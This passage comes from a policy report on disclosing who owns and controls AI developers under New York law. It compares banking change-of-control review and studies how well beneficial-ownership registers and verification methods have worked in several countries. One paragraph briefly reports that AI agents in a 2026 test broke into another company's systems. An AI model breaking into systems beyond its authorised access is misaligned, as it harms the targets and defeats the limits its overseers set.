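New York's rule is harder to remove than the federal one was, because repealing it takes a vote of the legislature rather than a signature. The federal government could still try to remove it, since an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Davis Polk considers the effect of federal policy on the RAISE Act uncertain.

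### Notice afterwards or approval beforehand

Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants to acquire control of an American bank must give its federal regulator 60 days' written notice before the deal closes. Control means the power to direct the bank's management or policies, or to vote at least 25% of any class of its voting shares. Regulators also presume control at 10% if the bank has shares registered under federal securities law, or if nobody else would hold more of that class. The buyer can contest this presumption.

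The notice covers the buyer's business history and finances, the source of the money, and any plans to sell the bank's assets or merge it. The regulator announces the proposal and takes comments. It investigates the buyer's competence, experience, integrity and financial ability, and it must determine for itself whether the information is accurate and complete, a duty missing from section 1428. It can then extend the review or disapprove the purchase. If it does neither, the purchase can go ahead. Companies, unlike individuals, generally need the Federal Reserve's express approval before they take control of a bank.

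Suppose a private AI developer files its first statement on 1 January 2027, and on 1 June an investor buys shares carrying 12% of its votes and becomes its largest shareholder.

| Rule | When the regulator hears of the purchase | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A filing every two years and nothing else | 1 January 2029 | Update its records |
| Section 1428, if the change is material | Some time after 1 June 2027 | Fine the developer if it does not file |
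| Notice within 72 hours, as for safety incidents | By 4 June 2027 | Ask questions while the deal is fresh |
| Review on the banking model | By 2 April 2027 | Investigate, and disapprove the purchase |

Prior review would give regulators earlier notice of changes in who controls an AI developer. Musk announced SpaceX's purchase of xAI after it had happened, whereas a regulator under the banking model would have known about it two months earlier. New York's financial regulator also has experience with such reviews outside banking. Its rules for virtual-currency businesses require its written approval before control of a licensed firm changes, and they presume that anyone with 10% or more of the votes has control.

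One argument against requiring approval is that a regulator would need grounds for refusing a buyer. Banking law has developed criteria over decades for who is unfit to own a bank, many of them financial, such as whether the buyer could support the bank in a crisis. There are no agreed criteria for owners of AI developers. Without them, officials would have a say in who owns some of the most powerful companies in the world and could use it to reward friends. Another argument is that developers raise money often, and a 60-day wait at each large round would be costly for a company that has to pay for chips.

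For share purchases, notice within a few days is probably the better rule, because a court or a later law can still force a sale if the new owner turns out to be a problem. A waiting period would be most valuable before a transfer of the weights, because nobody can reliably recall a copy once it has left. Section 1428 requires only a renewed statement after such a transfer, and only if legal ownership has passed.

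### Sharing filings between regulators

If only one state collects ownership statements, the others could ask to see them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, makes a similar proposal for confidential reports on frontier AI safety, which states would share securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. His main concern is models that a laboratory uses internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than its public ones. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, most running on an unreleased research model, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

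The proposal covers safety reports, and extending it to ownership statements would take some legal work. The RAISE Act expressly allows DIGIT to send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and it exempts those copies from New York's public-records law. It has no such provision for ownership statements. DIGIT might be able to share them under its general powers, but copies held by California could then be open to requests under that state's public-records law. An investor who accepted disclosure to one New York office could fairly object if its name became public that way, so the agencies should agree on confidentiality before the first transfer.

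Regulators could also share information across the Atlantic. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites Article 78(5) of the Act, which lets EU regulators share information they receive with authorities outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. This could help American states with safety incidents, since OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. Ownership information would have to come from New York, which will have a list of shareholders that the Commission does not routinely collect.

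## How well beneficial-ownership registers have worked

For a decade, governments have kept lists of ordinary companies' owners similar to the one New York will keep for AI developers. Britain set up the first public register of companies' beneficial owners in 2016, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. In the World Bank review *Beneficial Ownership Registers*, Hartmann (2024) counts 34 countries with registration laws in 2018 and 97 in 2022.

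Whether registers are complete and whether they change behaviour need separate evidence, because a register with many gaps can still deter people who want to stay hidden, and an accurate one changes nothing if nobody reads it. There is far more evidence on completeness. Hartmann concedes that the impact of registers remains hard to measure. U4 cites British Treasury research as showing that a public register would save police time worth twice its combined cost to government and business. But this was a forecast, because the Treasury did the research in 2002 and updated it in 2013, before Britain had a register.

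### Errors in company registers

Some countries were slow to get companies to file. U4 reports that 16% of Ukrainian companies had submitted ownership information by August 2017, three years after the law came in, and 20% by the end of 2018. Luxembourg extended its deadline by three months because only 47% of companies had filed on time.

In Britain the problem was more with what companies filed. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the PSC register by the campaign group Global Witness, found more than 335,000 companies that claimed to have no PSC, and about 4,000 listed owners whose dates of birth made them under two years old. Many of the claims to have no PSC were probably true, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25%. The dates of birth were presumably typing errors, but nobody had caught them. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi,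 2025) mentions Jesus Christ and Donald Duck among the fake names that fraudsters had used to register companies.

FATF criticised the lack of verified information on the British register in 2018, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement*. Britain has since begun to verify identities, which should stop people from registering under made-up names but not a real person from standing in for somebody else.

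### Overseas owners of British property

The best-studied register, the UK's Register of Overseas Entities, is narrower and covers only overseas companies that own land in the UK. They must register with Companies House, the company registrar, and name their beneficial owners. Parliament rushed through the law that created the register after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The register went live on 1 August 2022, and companies that already owned land had until 31 January 2023 to join. A company that buys land now cannot get legal title until it has registered.

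Researchers like this register because they can check it against a second list, which they can't do with most company registers. The Land Registry for England and Wales separately publishes the properties that overseas companies own, so researchers can find companies that own property but never registered.

*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared the two lists as they stood in August 2023. Essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for 109,000 of the 152,000 properties held by overseas companies (71%).

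| Gap | Properties | Share of all 152,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching entry on the register | 15,000 | 10% |
| The company declares no beneficial owner | 11,000 | 7% |
| A trust is part of the structure | At least 69,000 | 45% |
| An unincorporated partnership is part of the structure | At least 2,400 | 2% |
| The declared owner is itself a company | 69,000 | 45% |

The rows overlap, so they add up to more than 109,000. They also include both lawbreaking and lawful secrecy. Advani and colleagues attribute between 9,000 and 13,000 of the 15,000 properties with no match to companies that had probably broken the law by not registering, and the rest to bad data. A company may lawfully name another company as its owner if the second company discloses its own owners elsewhere, but for about 8,000 properties there seemed to be no valid basis for doing so. Most of the trusts had reported their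 details to the government, which did not make those details public. The worst gap was 17,000 properties whose legal owners were acting as trustees and had not told any part of government whom they were acting for.

Companies House, however, claimed a compliance rate of around 90% for the same register in a September 2023 blog post, *The Register of Overseas Entities*. Both figures can be right, because Companies House was counting companies that had filed, while Advani and colleagues were counting properties whose beneficiaries a member of the public could identify.

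The government also disputes the stricter standard. It argues that the register should reveal the overseas company's owner, who may not be the person who benefits from the land, and that information about trusts is for officials only. Advani and colleagues recalculated using the government's standard and still found essential information missing for 31% of the properties.

The 71% figure also needs care because it counts an owner as disclosed only if that person has a right to benefit from the property, and leaves out anyone who merely has influence over the company. That suits the study of hidden wealth, but a safety regulator would want to know who has influence rather than who benefits. When a family trust owns a property, the trustees are usually hired professionals whose names reveal little. At Larkfield AI, however, the charitable trust appoints most of the board, so an outsider needs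 to know who the trustees are.

### Counts since 2023

Registration improved quickly. On the day after the January 2023 deadline, Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2023) found that the owners of almost 35,000 of about 93,000 properties had yet to register. Three years later, *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026), by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, found no registration in 8% of cases, and in only 1% of purchases made in 2025.

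Disclosure of the people behind the companies is much worse. Tax Policy Associates found that the real owner was hidden in 44% of cases: 8% had no registration, 10% claimed to have no beneficial owner, 5% named only a foreign company and 21% named only trustees. The earlier figure of 71% came from a study that counted properties differently and used different categories, so the fall to 44% does not show progress. The think tank's headline figure for the value of property with hidden owners is about £190 billion, but its breakdown by category adds up to £163 billion. It describes all these values as order-of-magnitude estimates.

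The share of owners who claim to have no beneficial owner has risen from 9% for purchases before 2023 to 19% for purchases in 2025. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has emboldened people to make false statements. That is plausible, but the mix of buyers may also have changed. Pension funds and other widely held investors often have no one above the 25% threshold, so the share would rise even if no one made false statements, provided such investors made up more of the buyers in 2025.

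With trustees, the law is disputed as well as the facts. A professional trust company may hold hundreds of properties for hundreds of clients. Each client typically sends it a "letter of wishes", which the trustee need not follow but in practice always does. The trust industry argues that no client has significant influence over the trust company as a whole, so no client has to appear on the register. Tax Policy Associates replies that the legal test is influence over the particular trust, and that each client normally has a separate one. It understands that the responsible government department agrees. Of the 201 professional trustees in its data, 181 had never disclosed a true beneficial owner.

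Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026) reports that since 2025 the agency has released trust information to members of the public who apply for it. It also reports that the tax authority sees more opportunities to spot unpaid tax because of shared data, but gives no figures.

### Fines and blocked sales

Britain has hardly enforced the rules with fines. According to Tax Policy Associates, Companies House issued 444 fines over two years and collected 14 of them. A pilot scheme to fine ordinary British companies that file their annual statement late has had little more success. Mondaq's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact* reports 192 penalty notices and 12 payments.

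No one seems to have been penalised in 2025 for reporting false owners or failing to report owners. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many overseas entities had broken the beneficial-ownership rules the year before. The minister replied in a written answer that Companies House had not identified any (McDougall, 2026, *Foreign Companies*). He added that a company unable to identify its owners may lawfully give details of its managing officers instead. Given what outsiders had found in the same register five months earlier, Companies House probably identified none because it had done little checking.

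Tying registration to land sales works much better. A buyer must register to get legal title, and the buyer's lawyer and lender have their own reasons to insist on it. This is probably why only 1% of recent buyers are missing from the register. But the Land Registry only needs to know that the company has registered. Nobody involved in the sale has much reason to ask whether the entry is true, which is where the register does worst.

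### Whether property buyers changed their behaviour

Collin and colleagues tested whether the register deterred buyers who wanted secrecy. They compared the change in purchases by companies based in tax havens with the change in purchases by companies from other foreign countries, a method called difference-in-differences. The law should mainly affect the haven companies, since owners often choose havens for their secrecy. The comparison group was needed because the war, rising interest rates and other events could also have changed purchases after the law.

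Suppose, with invented numbers, that haven companies bought 100 properties a month before the law and 80 afterwards, while other foreign companies went from 50 to 45. Purchases fell by 20 in the first group and by 5 in the second. If whatever caused the drop of 5 hit both groups equally, the law accounts for the remaining 15. The study's basic equation does the same thing for 134 jurisdictions over 48 months:

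purchases = β × (haven × after February 2022) + jurisdiction effect + month effect + error

The jurisdiction effect controls for lasting differences, such as Jersey always buying more than Japan, and the month effect controls for anything that affects every jurisdiction at once. β is then the extra change in purchases from havens compared with non-havens. It measures the law's effect only if the two would have moved in parallel without the law, as they had in the two years before it.

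Property purchases through havens fell clearly. The probability of any purchase from a given haven in a given month fell by 5.7 percentage points. On average, each haven accounted for 3.6 fewer purchases a month, worth about £4.8 million. Across 53 havens, that comes to around £255 million a month, or £5.6 billion by the end of 2023. Most of this reduction comes from Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands. Without those five, the estimate drops to about £25 million a month. The fall in purchases remains statistically significant, but the larger totals depend on including them.

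Collin and colleagues found no rise in sales by existing owners, and the stock of property held through havens fell by roughly 5% relative to the comparison group. The evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence on purchases, because only two of the six estimates are significant at the 5% level. Owners could not avoid registering by selling quickly, because the law also covered anyone who sold after 28 February 2022. The study found no effect on house prices and no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious-looking British companies.

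Sanctions on Russia are the obvious alternative explanation, since they began in the same month. To test this, the researchers used leaked company records to estimate roughly which havens Russians used most, then removed those havens from the analysis one at a time, starting with the most popular. On most measures, they could remove between ten and thirteen before the result lost statistical significance. Purchases also kept falling after the register went live in August 2022. Sanctions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Rising interest rates could still have hit buyers from havens harder than other buyers, although the researchers could find no other shock that did.

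They also checked how much the register revealed. Using a copy from February 2025, they followed each chain of companies upwards until they reached a person, a British company or a dead end. The chain led to a person or a British company for 73% of haven companies that had filed ownership information, compared with 66% of the others. They then removed probable nominees, meaning anyone with an address in a tax haven and anyone who appeared only behind a trust or nominee firm. The haven figure fell to 42%, while the other barely changed. The address rule is crude and is bound to affect haven companies most, because it excludes even a Jersey resident who openly owns a Jersey company. The true figure for havens is probably between 42% and 73%.

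The register deterred some buyers while showing the public the real owners of perhaps half the haven companies on it. Buyers deciding whether to risk exposure do not know how good the checks will be in five years. The law seems to have had less effect where owners could still hide. The biggest havens had the fewest visible owners, and havens with fewer visible owners tended to keep more of their property. This last pattern is based on a handful of havens and may have other causes.

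### The American property rule that changed nothing measurable

The same three researchers had earlier studied a similar American rule and found no effect. From 2016 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, required companies that bought expensive homes in certain counties without a mortgage to name their beneficial owners, but only to FinCEN. The EU Tax Observatory's *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* summarises the study, which used data on 39 million transactions from 2014 to 2019. FinCEN extended the rule in stages, so the researchers could compare counties where it already applied with those where it would apply later, 18 in all. Neither the number nor the value of companies' cash purchases changed, and there was little sign that buyers tried to evade the rule.

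Collin and colleagues think publicity explains much of the difference. Journalists have used the British register for dozens of stories about oligarchs and politicians, whereas FinCEN published nothing and rarely shared its data even with other agencies. They admit they cannot test this directly, and other differences could matter just as much. The British rule covers the whole country, applies to property that companies already owned, and denies legal title to buyers who ignore it.

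The American data were also less suited to finding an effect. In the British study, the researchers could separate buyers from tax havens, who had most to hide, from other foreign buyers. In the American data, 99.5% of companies gave a US address, so a secretive foreign buyer looked the same as a local landlord with a company. If the rule put off a few secretive buyers, their absence could easily have gone unnoticed among thousands of ordinary purchases. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to making registers public.

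### How easily people could buy an anonymous company

A register relies on someone having asked who owns the company, and often that is a firm that sets up companies for clients. In a field experiment published as the 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,000 emails to nearly 4,000 of these firms in over 180 countries. International rules required the firms to identify their customers. The researchers randomly varied the emails so that some customers looked harmless and others looked likely to be corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

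In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules, or even the penalties, did not make firms more careful, and offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less careful.

The experiment predates nearly all of today's registers, so it cannot show how well they work. It does show that the people who were supposed to apply a rule often failed to do so. It measured only replies to emails, however, and some of the careless firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. At that time, an investor who wanted an anonymous company to hold shares in an AI developer would have had to send only a few emails.

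### The European ruling on public access

The European Union first limited access to its registers, then opened them, then restricted them again. According to U4, rules that took effect in 2017 gave access to people with a "legitimate interest", and a 2018 directive required countries to open their company registers to everyone by January 2020.

On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement to give the general public access to beneficial-ownership data. The cases came from Luxembourg, and one involved a company owner who feared kidnapping and extortion. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim, but held that publishing owners' names and the size of their holdings seriously interfered with their rights to private life and data protection. Anyone could use the data to build a picture of an owner's wealth and investments, and could keep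 and spread copies that the owner could not recall. The court was not persuaded that this interference was strictly necessary. The EU's lawmakers had argued that a "legitimate interest" in access was hard to define, but the court held that this difficulty did not justify opening the data to everyone.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. A 2024 directive then set common rules on access. It presumes that journalists, academics and civil-society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. Countries had until July 2026 to put these rules into national law. Some countries still let anyone search their registers.

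According to Collin and colleagues, the court was also influenced by a lack of evidence that public access did any good. Their own evidence appeared more than two years after the ruling and concerns foreign owners of British land, so it might not have changed the outcome. The ruling also leaves room for narrower rules. The directive covered almost every company in the EU. A law that publicly identified only the people with decisive power over a few AI developers would affect the privacy of far fewer people, though no court appears to have considered such a law.

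### The American register's short life

Congress created a national register through the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies were to start filing in 2024. Only authorised agencies and some financial institutions could use the register, not the public. Court challenges soon disrupted enforcement, as BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* recounts. FinCEN suspended the requirements, and on 26 March 2025 it issued an interim rule exempting American companies. That rule became permanent in August 2026. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, reports that 99.9% of companies are now exempt.

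The Treasury relies on a clause that, in its words, "expressly gives the Secretary broad authority to exempt entities", according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on 27 October 2026 to overturn both rules. They argue that a power to make exemptions does not extend to exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and that the Treasury's plan to delete the data it holds on Americans would break federal record-keeping rules.

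The remaining reporting requirements are of little use for tracing investors in AI developers. A foreign investment fund registered in the United States has to report at most one person, a non-American with substantial control over it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. If an American runs the fund, it may have nobody to report. Banks still collect the names of their business customers' owners under a separate rule. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to that rule, including how often banks must collect the names, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

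The American register never ran normally for long enough to show whether it worked. Opponents defeated it through legal and political challenges, many of which concerned the burden on small businesses. The largest AI developers could not object to a register on those grounds, but they could hire better lawyers to challenge it on others.

### Applying this to AI developers

The closest precedents for a register of AI developers are probably small registers that cover a single industry. Myanmar asked 163 oil, gas and mining companies to name every owner with 5% or more, and 121 did so, according to U4. The 42 that did not were a quarter of the total, which is a large share, but they were few enough for an official to telephone each one. New York will have far fewer companies to contact, and all of them are well known, so failure to file, which took up much of the early effort in Britain and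 Ukraine, should hardly be a problem.

If a developer did refuse, the British experience suggests that withholding something it wants would work better than fining it. New York bans developers from operating without a current statement, but it has no equivalent of the Land Registry, which every property buyer has to go through. Slovakia withholds public contracts from companies that don't disclose their owners, and those that break the rules can lose access to such contracts for up to three years. The same approach might work for AI developers, since several of them sell to governments.

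Prominence helps less with accuracy. Tax Policy Associates could often work out who owned the most expensive properties because the press had covered the sale, but it usually could not identify the owner of a £10 million house. The press also covers AI developers' large funding rounds, but its reports typically name a fund, whose own investors may be as hard to identify as the owner of that house.

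Large lawful businesses also get these filings wrong, or interpret the rules in ways that reveal little. Christian Dior's shop in London belongs to a Luxembourg company, which registers a company in the LVMH luxury group as its beneficial owner. The law lets disclosure stop at the group's parent because it is listed on a stock exchange, but the filing seems to name the wrong LVMH company. The Arnault family controls 65% of the parent's votes, and Tax Policy Associates asks whether Bernard Arnault should be on the register. The same question applies to xAI, because a filing that stopped at SpaceX would leave out Elon Musk.

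A listed company can go further, as the investment group Blackstone did. It considered whether anyone had significant influence over it in practice, and registered its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, as the beneficial owner of more than 1,000 properties. Brookfield, another large investor, named a Bermudan company that did not belong on the register. It should probably have declared that it had no beneficial owner, but that would have given the public less information than the incorrect entry. AI developers are more likely to file like Brookfield or LVMH than like an oligarch's shell company, so officials will need people who can argue about what the rules mean.

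The evidence on deterrence is harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Someone who wants to avoid the British register can buy a flat in Dubai instead, but a frontier developer cannot become anonymous. Its investors can stay anonymous, and disclosure might lead some of them to invest elsewhere or keep their stakes just below the reporting threshold. A government worried about hostile foreign money might welcome their departure, but nobody has measured whether disclosure would cause it.

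Researchers also could not apply the British study's methods to AI developers, because a dozen companies are too few for that kind of statistical analysis. Officials would have to check each entry in the register against whatever lawsuits and leaks reveal. For example, Uart International, a Panamanian company that bought a £12 million house in Oxfordshire, registered with Companies House and named a British Virgin Islands company as its beneficial owner. Only the leaked Pandora Papers showed that a former Russian deputy finance minister ultimately controlled that company.

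## Checking whether a declaration is true

Only a leak exposed the owner of Uart International, and officials cannot rely on leaks. Suppose Larkfield AI declares that its founder holds all the ordinary votes. To check this themselves, officials have to establish that the founder exists, that a stranger did not make the filing without the founder's knowledge, and that the founder does not vote the shares on somebody else's instructions.

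Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* distinguishes a registrar's task of confirming a person's identity from that of understanding the person's relationship to a company. A passport can confirm identity but not the relationship. For AI developers, the relationship is harder to establish and more important, because their founders and main investors are mostly well known.

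| Method | Does the person exist? | Is the filing genuine? | Does the person hold the control stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Yes | Partly, if the person must approve the filing | No |
| Matching against other records | Yes | Seldom | Partly, if another agency recorded the same stake |
| Supporting documents | Partly | Partly, through signatures | Yes, unless a document is forged or missing |
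| Reports from banks and advisers | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the bank did its own research |
| Certificate from a liable professional | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the professional is honest and saw everything |
| Audit of selected filings | Yes | Yes | As far as the auditor digs |
| Sanctions | No | No | No, but they make lying costlier |

### Britain's identity checks

FATF's minimum identity check requires the registrar to see a government identity document and confirm that it is authentic, or to match the person's details against a government list such as the passport register. Britain has required such checks of directors and people with significant control since 18 November 2025. Each person proves their identity once and receives a personal code, which they must submit for every position they hold. Geary (2026), whose firm is an authorised verification agent, explains in *Millions of directors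 still unverified* that people can verify directly through a government app that reads a biometric passport, and that authorised agents can verify people in over 120 countries.

A new company cannot register until its directors have verified their identities. Its people with significant control (PSCs) then have 14 days to verify theirs. Existing directors had to verify by the date of their company's next confirmation statement, an annual return confirming that the company's details are current. The last of those dates was 17 November 2026.

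Take-up of identity verification was slow at first. Companies House counted 3.81 million personal codes by the end of March, against an expected six to seven million people (*Third progress report*, 2026). By the end of June, 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had submitted their codes (PKF Francis Clark, *Companies House identity verification*, 2026). The official series behind these rates counts appointments rather than people (Companies House, 2026), and many of those who had not submitted codes had not yet reached their deadline.

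Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement by 11 November, and that 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so that 11.4% is more than 600,000.

The 88.1% figure is better evidence about directors than about owners, because companies file directors' codes with the confirmation statement. PSCs who are not directors have a separate deadline, in the first 14 days of their birth month. A company could therefore presumably count as compliant while its controlling shareholder had not verified. Companies House told accountants in August that PSCs were a particular problem, according to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), partly because directors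 who are also PSCs have to enter their code for each role and often overlook the second. This innocent mistake probably explains a large share of the cases.

The checks have improved some of the data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses. In the week before the checks became compulsory, companies made 15,300 changes to their PSC entries, 62% more than a year earlier. Some companies were presumably updating old entries, and some owners may have been leaving the register before they had to verify their identity, but the count does not separate the two.

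Enforcement has mostly consisted of letters, with Companies House sending 983,000 between November 2025 and May 2026, when 183,000 PSCs were in default, according to figures obtained by Spotlight on Corruption. In September a court convicted three directors in the first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct. The agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) gives the fines as £80, £166 and £307, before costs. The largest went to a director who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague carry on. Companies House has since begun what it calls targeted enforcement, and wants every company to be compliant or facing action by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register.

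The system does not yet cover everyone who matters. People who file documents for a company will not have to verify their identity before November 2027 at the earliest. By March 2026, Companies House had redacted 77,900 incorporation documents because they contained personal data used without consent. The people named were often real, so proof that they existed would not have revealed the misuse. The personal code should make such misuse harder, since a stranger would need the code as well as the name. There is also no date for covering the officers of a company that is itself registered as a PSC, which would matter for a developer with a British holding company.

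### Why a verified person can still be a front

Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes directors, often recruited through Facebook, who lend their names to companies they don't control. It predicted that identity checks would increase their number, because fraudsters who could no longer invent a director would have to hire one. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened, but Companies House lists front directors and complicit agents among the common forms of abuse.

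Fronting can also be lawful. Owners who want privacy can appoint nominee directors and shareholders. *ECSH52200*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, notes that the register lists nominees without distinguishing them from other directors and shareholders.

At an AI developer, the person acting as a front would probably be more respectable. In return for start-up money, Larkfield's founder might have signed a private deed promising to vote as a foreign backer directs. The founder would pass the passport check, and the share ledger would be correct. The backer would be a person with significant control (PSC) under British law, but only the deed, the bank transfer or a long pattern of votes would reveal the backer's control.

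### Matching against other records

Matching compares a declaration with records that somebody else keeps for another purpose. An owner who lies to the company registrar then has to tell the tax office the same lie, or risk being caught if the two compare records. In Britain, Companies House, the tax authority and the Insolvency Service now share intelligence and look for linked networks of directors, addresses and filings. In the year to March 2026, Companies House shared intelligence or made referrals on 231 cases, which led the Insolvency Service to open 19 investigations.

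Names alone are a poor basis for matching records. Open Ownership cites an accountant whose client had over 150 companies, most with nearly identical names such as "A1A A1A Limited" and "1AAA1 Limited". A reliable identifier avoids this confusion. It could be a passport or tax number for a person, and a registration number or Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that works across borders, for a company.

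Matching also requires exact figures, but the British register records shareholdings only in bands. If one person declares a stake between 25% and 50% and another declares one between 50% and 75%, the total could be anything from about 75% to about 125%, so an official cannot tell whether the two declarations conflict. If the declarations gave exact figures of 45% and 70%, the official could see that at least one was wrong. The problem is worse in New York, where section 1428 does not require percentages at all.

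Foreign records are useful mainly for checking simple facts, such as whether an entity still exists. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had marked 339 overseas entities that it reasonably believed no longer existed in their home countries. It is harder to establish from foreign records how someone holds control. Latvia wants documents even from owners already registered in another EU country. An official at its register told Open ownership that this is because countries record control differently, and a German entry may not show whether a person holds a company directly or through others.

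### Supporting documents

Documents can show how someone controls a company, which a match between two databases rarely does. Austria requires companies to keep the documents that prove who owns them, such as trust deeds and share certificates, and the registry can demand to see them.

A document supporting a declaration can itself be false. In one British case, five companies with no genuine business filed accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million, and falsely named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without those firms' knowledge. A telephone call to any of the firms would have exposed the accounts, so officials should confirm a certificate with the person who supposedly signed it, using contact details from somewhere other than the filing.

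### Discrepancy reports in Germany

Banks and lawyers often investigate a company's owners more thoroughly than a registrar can. *Implementation of COSP Resolution 10/6* (2025), a set of case studies by the United Nations crime office (UNODC) and Open Ownership, describes how Germany has used these investigations to check its register since 2020. Businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, and some authorities, must report to the register when they identify different owners from those listed, cannot identify any owner, or cannot find the company. The register can then ask the company for an explanation or refer the case to the Federal Office of Administration.

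The large number of reports has put staff under time pressure, so software now handles the simple ones and people handle the rest. UNODC and Open Ownership give no figure for how many reports turned out to be right, so it is hard to judge how much false information the system catches. The absence of a report is also ambiguous, because the bank may have reached the same answer as the register independently or copied it from the register.

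A developer's bank, auditor and lawyers all learn about its owners during a funding round, so a similar duty in New York could work well. They would first need to see the developer's declaration, and DIGIT has not decided who may read the ownership statements. Germany gives banks and notaries access through an automated connection.

### Liable professionals in Slovakia

Slovakia makes an outside professional responsible for the declaration. Since 2017, any company that wants public contracts, subsidies or other public money has had to register its owners through an "authorised person" (a lawyer, notary, auditor, bank or tax adviser). The authorised person independently identifies the owners and publishes a document showing the chain of ownership and control. They repeat the check every year and before certain events, such as a payment above €1 million under a public contract.

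If the entry proves false, a court can fine the company up to €1 million and its executives up to €100,000. The authorised person guarantees payment of the executives' fines unless that person can show proper diligence. Authorised persons must be based in Slovakia, so its courts can always reach someone even if the company and its owners are abroad.

Once a court has reasonable doubts about an entry, the company must prove that the entry is correct, using foreign documents that the court could not obtain itself. This suits ownership disputes, where the company can usually get documents that the state often cannot.

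The published results show that nearly everyone registered, but not how many of the filings were accurate. By 2020, over 31,000 entities had registered. In 2018 and 2019, only 40 public contracts, worth €15.5 million, lacked registered owners, while contracts worth about €29 billion complied. UNODC and Open Ownership call the register a proven deterrent, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

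The company also chooses and pays the professional, who may not want to lose a client. Relying on agents has caused problems in Britain, where three connected firms helped to register more than 11,000 companies for overseas clients, mostly in China, without any anti-money-laundering checks. A court has since shut the three firms down. By March 2026, Companies House had suspended 74 authorised agents and struck 56 from its list. Making professionals liable, as Slovakia does, gives them a reason to refuse a bad client, but a guarantee of €100,000 is small compared with the fees from one large AI funding round.

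### Random audits in Austria

Austria has about 400,000 legal entities and arrangements and receives between 15,000 and 20,000 ownership reports a month, far more than its small registry can read. Software draws up a monthly shortlist, choosing a third of the reports at random and the rest by scoring them against 30 risk indicators. Two of these indicators flag ownership chains that run abroad or through a high-risk country. Staff then check the shortlisted reports by hand against identity documents and other databases. They also keep a guide to foreign registers that lists what kinds of company each country allows and what proves ownership there. An incorrect report can lead to a fine of up to €200,000.

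The random third matters because the indicators come from past cases and may miss a new trick. It could also show how common errors are across the whole register, which a sample of suspicious filings cannot. UNODC and Open Ownership do not report the error rate the Austrians found. They conclude that a team's size does not determine whether verification succeeds, but without that rate the conclusion rests on the system's design.

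New York can check every filer, but random selection could still help inside a file. Suppose a developer has 60 shareholders below the 5% threshold, and five of them secretly hold shares for the same investor, who could own almost a quarter of the company this way. DIGIT picks 12 of the 60 at random and asks each to prove whose money paid for the shares. The chance of picking at least one of the five is

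1 − (48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56),

or about 69%. A front with well-prepared papers might still pass, but the investor would need five sets of them.

### Sanctions that remove the benefit of lying

Sanctions affect how many false declarations officials receive. The maximum fine for breaking Britain's identity rules is only £2,000.

The Companies Act 2006 provides a stronger sanction by letting a British company freeze the shares of someone who ignores its questions about who controls them. That person then cannot sell the shares, collect dividends or vote, and losing the votes defeats the purpose of buying shares to gain influence.

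New York would struggle to copy this, because American courts generally leave shareholders' voting rights to the law of the state where the company is incorporated, often Delaware. New York has more freedom over its own spending, and could copy Slovakia's ban on public contracts.

### A check on one AI developer

DIGIT could probably use its form to demand the documents behind the names, including side letters and proxies. A side letter is a private agreement that gives one investor rights beyond the standard contract, and a proxy authorizes someone to vote another shareholder's shares.

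| Document | What it shows | What to compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share ledger | Who legally holds each share, and since when | Number of shares issued; funding announcements | Totals that differ; transfers just before the filing date |
| Charter and bylaws | Votes per share, vetoes, who appoints directors | The official copy from the state of incorporation | An amendment missing from the developer's copy |
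| Side letters and shareholder agreements | Extra rights for particular investors | The index of documents from each funding round | An entry in the index with no document |
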